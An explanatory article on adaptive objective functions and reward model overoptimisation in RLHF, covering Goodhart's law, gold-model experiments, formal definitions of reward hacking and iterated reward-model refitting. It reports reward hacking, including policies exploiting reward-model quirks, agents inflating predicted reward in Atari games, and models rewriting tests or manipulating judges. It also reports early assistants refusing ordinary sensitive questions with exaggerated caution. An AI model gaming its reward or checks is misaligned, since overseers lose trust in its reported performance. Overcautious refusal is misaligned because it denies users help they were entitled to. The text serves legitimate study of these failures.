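# Adaptive objective functions: updating a proxy from feedback so that it keeps tracking the real outcome

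## What an adaptive objective is and why fixed proxies fail

An adaptive objective function is a reward, score or target that people revise in response to feedback while some process is optimising for it. With a fixed objective, which is more common, a designer picks a measurable quantity, and an algorithm, a firm or a fishing fleet pushes it up for as long as it can. Adaptive objectives are used in training AI systems, in online services that learn from their users' reactions, and in managing fisheries and wildlife, where managers use monitoring data to revise the rules for the next harvest. In each case, people hope that a revised target will stay closer to what they want than a fixed one does.

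### The basic terms

The *true objective* is what the people in charge actually want. They usually can't measure it directly, so they measure something related, called a *proxy*. Neth's decision theory paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. The *optimiser* is whatever pushes the proxy up, such as a training algorithm or a person whose bonus depends on it. To check whether the proxy still tracks the true objective, people need an *outcome measure*, an estimate of the true objective that they keep out of the optimisation and use only as a check. The *gap* is the difference between how well things are going by the proxy and by the outcome measure, and it is hard to estimate. The *feedback channel* is the route by which evidence about outcomes reaches the person or system that revises the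 proxy.

Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself as it produces answers. In classical reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so engineers instead use a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an answer, as Lambert explains in *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook.

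Training a policy against such a model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, have people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and fit a reward model $R$ to those choices. The usual fit assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))})$, so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to score as high as possible on the reward model.

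Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the full problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before training. The second term is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the original ones. The formula in *Definitions*, the same textbook's glossary, is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log(P(x)/Q(x))$. Suppose a starting model apologises in 10% of its answers and the trained model in 50% (invented numbers). Counting only whether an answer contains an apology, the divergence is about 0.51; with no change in behaviour it would be zero. A larger $\beta$ ties the policy more tightly to its starting point.

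### Goodhart's law, and an illustration

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, credits it to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin. Goodhart's own sentence is arguably more useful because it locates the failure in the relation between two quantities. A relation observed under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

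In machine learning this is usually called *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model does improve at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy doesn't quite match the true objective. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the true objective, or at its expense, such as giving long, confident answers that score well without being helpful.

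In a made-up example, someone has ten units of effort to split between the part of a job that the proxy measures, $m$, and the part that it doesn't, $u$, so $m+u=10$. The true value of the work is $\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{u}$, and the proxy is $m$.

| Measured effort $m$ (the proxy) | Unmeasured effort $u$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Square roots flatten out, so each extra unit of effort on one side adds less than the one before. At $m=2$ the measured part gets too little effort, and shifting effort towards it raises the true value. The true value peaks at $m=5$, where both sides get equal effort. After that, each shift loses more than it gains, and the last unit loses the most: going from $m=9$ to $m=10$ adds 0.16 on the measured side and loses 1.00 on the other. The proxy rises the whole way. Somebody who checked the true value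 only at $m=2$ and $m=8$ would find no change, even though the proxy had quadrupled.

### What the proxy leaves out

The most obvious problem with $m$ is that it omits $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Their running example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. As the recommender optimises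 the proxy, true utility rises for a while, flattens and then drops, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The eventual loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss grows without limit, but it requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and Neth points out that it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. In the effort example, $u$ cannot go below zero, so the true outcome falls no lower than 3.16. Neth offers a weaker condition that seems more plausible in real cases. Optimising a fixed proxy must eventually leave people worse off than at the start if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The effort example meets this condition if it starts from $m=2$, but not if it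 starts from $m=0$, with all effort on the unmeasured part, because the outcome then starts and ends at 3.16. These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the loss comes.

Making the proxy more complete may not fix this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy can match human values exactly on the other three settings and still rate the crash highest, and a strong enough optimiser will then pick the crash. The paper proves a related result for a finite model in which people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike. In that model, a test that tolerates disagreement on even one state can pass a proxy whose full optimisation leads to the worst outcome. The theorem does not establish how often training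 would produce such a proxy.

### Behaviour that the proxy's makers never sampled

A proxy can also fail when its inputs are complete. In the example with ten units of effort, an analyst might know the true value of the work only for $m=1$, 2 and 3, where it is 4.00, 4.24 and 4.38. She fits a straight line to these values and uses it as the proxy. The line fits very well over the range she sampled, but at $m=10$ it predicts about 5.7, while the true value is 3.16. Because the line keeps rising, an optimiser that maximises it chooses $m=10$.

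Reward models can fail in the same way. They are trained on people's comparisons of answers sampled from the policy before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons of the original policy's answers does not fix this. With unlimited comparisons, the fit converges on the best reward model for those answers. When no reward model of the chosen form can match human preferences everywhere, that model generally differs from the best one for the current policy's answers, just as a straight line fitted to data from $m=1$ to $m=3$ stays straight however much data is added. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that, by an accident of training, gave high scores to answers containing apologies,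 which a policy can exploit.

The KL penalty partly solves this problem by keeping the policy close to the behaviour on which the reward model is accurate, but the policy then misses any improvement that would require moving further away.

### The geometric account of 2024

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the solid, moving straight along the proxy's direction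 also increases the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each further face, with the same risk. A loss is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is wider.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on gridworlds, trees and random decision problems of at most 512 states, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect was common in them but far from universal. That percentage includes drops of any size and comes from toy problems that a computer can solve outright, so it shouldn't be applied to language models.

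They also derived a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle, the designer stops optimising once the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold that grows with the angle. With a correct limit, the rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of environment. An appendix sketches a way to lose less. When the stopping condition is met, the designer consults a resource-intensive source of information about the true reward, obtains a better proxy with a tighter limit on the angle, and continues optimising. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the source can keep improving the proxy until no error remains.

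### The adaptive loop

That appendix describes a small example of an adaptive objective. The optimiser acts on the current proxy, people observe the outcomes and revise the proxy, and the optimiser continues from its current position. In the effort example, the analyst lets $m$ rise from 2 to 5 and then looks again. The true values at $m=4$, 5 and 6 are 4.45, 4.47 and 4.45. Her new line is flat, so there is no reason to move, and 5 is in fact the best split. Had she let the optimiser run to $m=10$ first, the new line would have sloped downwards and sent effort back towards $u$, but only after the true value had fallen. Had she swapped the proxy from $m$ to $u$ once and left it there, effort would have run to $u=10$ and the true value would again have fallen to 3.16.

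Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of loop can raise true utility in every round. At regular intervals, the human rebuilds the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those where a small increase adds the most true utility for the resources used. The gains continue until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as the least important included one. In the effort example, this rule keeps $m$ as the proxy up to $m=5$ and then stops. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the optimiser does not waste resources, moves slowly relative to the interval between revisions, and does not hinder the human from changing the proxy. If the optimiser might waste resources, the best available guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

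Neth has a more basic objection to a stronger version of the result, which also reaches the optimum. Knowing which attributes matter most in each state requires knowing how true utility responds to each of them, and people use proxies because they don't know that. Neth suggests an alternative that requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. If they get worse, people stop optimising, build a better proxy and try again. This may not reach the best outcome, and it can go wrong when the harm arrives late or when something other than the optimiser caused it.

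### Three kinds of update

People say that they "updated the objective" when they have done one of three quite different things.

**Re-estimating a fixed goal** means learning to measure what people want better, while what they want stays the same. Examples include the analyst's second line and refitting a reward model on the current policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimisation shrank over repeated rounds, though the improvements then began to level off. In the effort example, re-estimation can repair both faults of the proxy, the missing $u$ and the line fitted too far from the action, but only if the feedback contains some information about $u$. If every report concerns $m$ alone, the analyst can revise the proxy weekly and still end at $m=10$.

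**Tracking a goal that changes.** Suppose the unmeasured work becomes more important, so the true value is now $\sqrt{m}+2\sqrt{u}$. The best split moves to $m=2$, worth 7.07, while the old optimum of $m=5$ yields 6.71. The analyst's old estimate was right when she made it, but averaging her old data with the new would now keep her somewhere between the two optima. In re-estimation, by contrast, old observations remain good evidence. Tracking corrects a proxy that is out of date, but not one that omits part of the true objective, and a tracker that responds quickly enough to follow real changes will also follow noise. The proofs by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Karwowski and colleagues both assume a fixed true objective, so neither covers this case.

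**Replacing the goal.** The people in charge may instead decide that only the measured part counts. Then $m=10$ is the right answer and the gap disappears, but the work has not improved and is still worth 3.16 by the old standard. This decision can be legitimate, but the disappearance of the gap is not evidence of a better proxy.

People often disagree about which of these has happened. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence and sceptics propose a harder one, others accuse them of moving the goalposts, meaning that they have replaced the goal. Neth argues that the sceptics are often just correcting an imperfect proxy for something they meant all along. The data alone may not show which has happened. If people rate the same behaviour lower this month than last, they may now understand it better, want something different, or have decided to adopt a new standard. Where the optimiser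 can influence the raters, it may have caused the change itself.

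## Measuring the gap between the proxy and the outcome

In the effort example, the analyst's first line gave the work at $m=5$ a score of about 4.77. After she refitted the line to nearby values, the same work scored about 4.46, which was closer to its true value of 4.47. Nobody can judge an adaptive proxy by its own score, because each revision changes the scale. A change in score across a revision may come from the work, the scale or both.

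The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, because the usual training method depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the model's predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. This makes two models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the newer one is easier to score well on.

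The first step, before revising the proxy, is to set up an outcome measure and use it to evaluate the starting policy. Preferably, nobody should use that measure even to choose between revisions.

### Choosing an outcome measure

A *gold reward model* is a reward model, much larger than the proxy, that stands in for people. It gives results within hours but takes a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both a proxy and a gold model, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. The main worry is that a gold model, which is itself fitted to human choices, may share an error with the proxy, and that error won't show up in the gap.

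An external benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, is usually cheap and quick to run, but it covers only what a program can check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a check on final answers gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning. Using a language model as the judge instead widens the coverage but introduces that model's biases.

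Fresh human ratings come closer to what people want, but they take days or weeks, and small differences quickly become expensive to detect. Suppose a new policy's answers are better 52% of the time. With perfect raters, 2,500 comparisons give a standard error of one percentage point, so the two-point edge is barely detectable. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75% and simulated this by flipping a quarter of their labels. Randomly flipping the same share here would lower the 52% to 51%, and reaching the same confidence would take 10,000 comparisons. Raters can also all make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

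Delayed real outcomes, such as whether a repair lasted or how many fish returned the next year, are the closest measures of the true objective. They may cost little to record, but they arrive late. If a team revises its policy every week and the outcome takes three months, each result reflects a policy about thirteen versions old. Other factors will also have affected the outcome by then, and the people who can't be traced may be the ones with the worst outcomes. It is probably sensible to take a cheap measurement at every checkpoint and an expensive one occasionally, to check that the two still agree.

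### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to plot the whole course of overoptimisation, but this would have needed far more human labels than they could afford. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

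They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy produces $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n has a convenient property: the KL divergence from the original policy follows directly from $n$, as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. (With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.) Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score $R$:

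$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $R$ is zero for the starting policy, $\alpha$ governs how fast optimisation raises $R$, and $\beta$ governs how fast that gain erodes. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also vary with the proxy's size and training data. $\alpha$ is the slope of the best-of-n curve at $d=0$. The reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope there, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

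The table shows a best-of-n curve with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, round numbers chosen for illustration, and an assumed proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$. Gao and colleagues found proxy scores harder to model than gold scores, but roughly linear in $d$.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
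| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 3.13 |

The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, but the gap grows from the first step, while the true outcome is still improving. A growing gap is not enough to show overoptimisation, because noise in the proxy also produces one. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gap keeps widening but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues connect this effect of noise with $\alpha$. They attribute most of $\beta$, and hence the actual fall, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

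Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it at $n=60{,}000$, where it predicted well. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

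Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. According to an OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reinforcement learning typically began to lower the true objective at around 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation.

### Later tests of the curves

Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall qualitatively with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. With noisy labels and a single reward model, removing the fall required a fairly heavy KL penalty, which hurt performance. They also trained five reward models and either used the lowest score or reduced the score where the models' scores differed. These methods removed the fall with a penalty one-twentieth as large and no notable loss of performance. All of these gains were measured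 with the gold model.

*Direct alignment algorithms* skip the reward model and fit the policy to preferences directly, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted the judgements well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems to be robust, but the exact formula is less certain than the 2022 results suggest.

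Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It models true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, with $M$ comparisons as the optimiser's only information about them. It proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow with $\log M$, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation.

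They tested the part of this about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is not well established for that proxy, though it fit significantly better than $\log M$ for both larger proxies with clean labels. The peak score grows slowly with either formula, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

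The proof assumes that people choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, but an adaptive loop collects comparisons in response to what the optimiser has found. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy and did not train a policy or ask any humans. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating their 2022 curves to models that could. This limit has become more pressing, as Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists rewriting tests and manipulating judges among the known forms of reward hacking.

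### What counts as reward hacking

A fall in gold score is easy to see on a graph, but researchers disagree about when to call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some pair of available policies satisfies

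$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, they are *unhackable*, and no improvement on the proxy can ever make things worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But that proxy is hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 points on both the proxy and the owner's scale, while always cleaning the kitchen earns zero on the proxy and one on the owner's scale.

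Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the true reward isn't constant and the available policies include every small variation around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant. In the geometric terms of Karwowski and colleagues, if the directions of two rewards differ at all, some small step increases one and decreases the other. Finite sets of policies allow other unhackable proxies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected.

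Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that no optimiser would ever visit, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Another drawback for an adaptive objective is that the definition only classifies a proxy as hackable or not, so a team could improve its proxy many times and it would still count as hackable.

The definition is more useful when applied to a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two, the optimised policy and a reference policy, so we only need to check whether the optimised policy scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than the reference.

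*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses that comparison to define reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people do. Cars optimised for average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In the language-model experiment, true reward fell from 16.37 for the reference policy to 9.16 after unrestrained optimisation of the proxy.

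The definitions give different results for the last row of the table above. Going from $n=147$ to $n=60{,}000$ raises the proxy and lowers the gold score, so the pair is hackable in Skalse's sense, and most people would call it overoptimised. Under Laidlaw's definition no hacking has occurred, because the gold score of 0.66 is still above the starting policy's zero. A team that used only Laidlaw's threshold could lose a third of its gains without detecting a problem.

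The correlation also yields a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case over every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the gain on the proxy, the proxy and true gains are both in standard deviations under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the visited states and actions have shifted. With $r=0.8$ and $g=1$, the true gain is at least 0.20 when $\chi^2=2$, but the worst case is a loss of 0.24 when $\chi^2=4$. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound gives a gain of 0.19 and a loss of 0.25, so the newer one is only slightly tighter in this example. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results when they train against their version, but their method optimises worst-case performance.

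The guarantee's weak point is $r$, because estimating it requires true rewards, which brings back the need for an outcome measure. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose $r$, and in their own search they settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task. The bound also doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In an adaptive loop, each revision of the proxy changes $r$, so an old estimate no longer applies. Laidlaw's definition is workable for detecting harm after the fact, but the guarantee depends on a value of $r$ that people mostly have to guess.

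### Trouble in the high-scoring tail

A correlation between the proxy and the outcome averages over ordinary behaviour, so it can miss failures in the unusual behaviour that an optimiser selects. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one answer in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the highest score. The model still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 picks a worthless answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. A realistic test on randomly chosen answers would give little warning of this. The check has to use the answers that the optimiser selects, starting with those that have the highest proxy scores.

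Averaging over prompts also produces a smooth curve that hides many large jumps on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n=10$ the selected answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At $n=100$ it was a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's and a gold score of −0.34. At $n=30{,}000$ it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold scores are probably wrong here too, since they rank the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer.

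Liu and colleagues had to exclude from their worst-case averages any run that reached a situation the reference policy had never visited, because the worst case there has no lower bound. They report the share of excluded runs separately, which is good practice because the average over the remaining runs could look good while that share grows.

### How an outcome measure decays

Keeping the outcome measure out of training is not quite enough, because people can also optimise for it when they choose between versions of the proxy. Suppose a team tries 20 revisions, none of which makes any real difference, and adopts the one with the best outcome reading. This is best-of-20 sampling with the outcome measure as the proxy. If each reading has a standard error of one point, the chosen revision will look about 1.9 points better than the average by luck alone.

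Fresh test prompts remove the part of this error that is due to chance, but not the systematic part. If a gold model scores long answers too highly, the team will tend to adopt revisions that lead to long answers, and the same gold model will favour those revisions again on new prompts. Only a different kind of measure, such as human ratings, can reveal the mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on the gold model they used as the "true" reward because, with enough optimisation, it could be hacked too.

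Published comparisons can also use the same measure to choose a setting and to report the result. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and Liu and colleagues object that nobody could make that choice in practice, where the true reward is unknown. A team can reduce this problem by keeping two measures, one for choosing among revisions and one that it reads rarely and never uses to choose. It also helps to record how many choices each measure has informed and to replace the measure when that number gets large.

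### Telling overoptimisation from noise

When an outcome reading drops, the cause may be overoptimisation or chance. A team can separate them as follows.

1. Before training, save the starting policy, split the test prompts at random into two halves, and decide how large a drop would matter.
2. At each checkpoint, score answers to the same prompts with the current proxy, a frozen copy of the original proxy and the outcome measure. The frozen copy keeps one scale constant across revisions.
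3. Use the first half of the prompts to find the checkpoint with the best outcome. Use the second half to measure the drop from that checkpoint to the latest one. The best of many noisy readings is usually a lucky one, so measuring the drop on the same prompts would make even a steady policy seem to decline.
4. Take the difference on each prompt and compare the average difference with its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 400 prompts in the second half, the standard error is 0.05. In the table above, the fall from 1.00 to 0.95 would be indistinguishable from chance, while the fall to 0.66 would be nearly seven standard errors. Repeat the training run with another random seed if the budget allows.
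5. If the drop is real, look at the proxy scores over the same stretch of training. If they rose, the cause is overoptimisation. If they fell too, the training itself has probably gone wrong. Then read the answers with the highest proxy scores, and have people rate a sample of them before revising the proxy.

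## Retraining a learned reward on the current policy's behaviour

After people rate the answers that an optimiser selected, engineers can add those ratings to the reward model's training data and refit the model. Repeating this after each round of training is called *iterated RLHF*. It assumes that people still want the same things and only the policy has changed, so the old comparisons concern answers that the policy may no longer give.

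### How one round works

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People mark the answer they prefer in each pair.
3. Engineers refit the reward model to these comparisons, often together with those from earlier rounds.
4. They optimise a policy against the new reward model, usually with a KL penalty, and go back to step 1 with the result.

The refit usually uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Its formula is the same as in ordinary RLHF, $P(a \succ b)=1/(1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))})$. Engineers make the recorded choices as probable as possible by choosing the $R$ that minimises the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$ over all pairs. If two answers differ in a single feature and a share $p$ of people prefer the one that has it, the best-fitting score difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

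Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original policy ends one answer in a thousand with a proverb. Among 1,000 pairs of its answers, only about two will have a proverb in just one answer. If people happened to prefer the answer with the proverb both times, the fitted model might give proverbs a bonus of 2 points, which amounts to predicting that people prefer them 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to collect the bonus, and soon half of its answers end in proverbs. About 500 of the next 1,000 pairs will have a proverb in just one answer. If people actually prefer the proverb only 30% of the time, refitting the model turns the bonus of 2 into a penalty of about 0.85, and the next round of optimisation removes the proverbs.

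The refit can also come too late. If the team waits until 99.9% of answers end in a proverb, only about two pairs in 1,000 will contain one answer that does and one that doesn't, as few as at the start. The refit will then have almost no comparisons from which to correct the score for proverbs.

*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, attributes reward hacking less to an inaccurate reward model than to a lack of supervision on the kinds of samples that optimisation produces. Its method continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF for language models, says that the original policy's answers mostly earn low rewards, so a reward model fitted to them can be badly calibrated on the high-scoring answers that optimisation produces. It describes iterated RLHF as effective but expensive and slow.

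### Early evidence from games and assistants

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran the loop continuously instead of in rounds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). While an agent played Atari games or controlled a simulated robot, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The researchers kept refitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent trained on the latest version. To predict which clip a person would prefer, the researchers added up the predicted rewards in each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available.

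To test whether the timing of the feedback mattered, they also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. They used 700 comparisons per run for the robots and 5,500 for the Atari games, with labels computed from the task's true reward. Feedback collected only at the beginning gave poor results. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because the early clips came from an agent that was losing most of its points, so the comparisons contained very little information about winning.

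Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when the reward model is no longer updated. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting with expert demonstrations and then using up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them spread over training. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with its predicted reward rising while its game score collapsed.

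In the original runs, new comparisons could lower the reward for this sort of behaviour as soon as it became common. The same pattern sometimes appeared, especially when the labels were noisy, but it was temporary. Ibarz and his co-authors found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. However, their new agents also started from scratch, so the reward model both stopped adapting and was used to train a different agent from the one it had developed alongside.

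Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied iterated RLHF to language models with 52 billion parameters. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which is the problem in the proverb example. To limit this, they gave crowdworkers snapshots of the policy from several stages of training at once.

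Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to the earlier one, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with identical settings. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons from the base data, and the other used the same number, split equally between base data, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and answers from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the quantity of data can't explain this preference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from the current policy, because the mixture was also more varied and a third of it came from best-of-n sampling.

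They also describe a failure that more rounds would probably not have fixed. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had chosen the *more harmful* of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. New comparisons collected under the same instructions would have had the same defect. The team partly solved the problem by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

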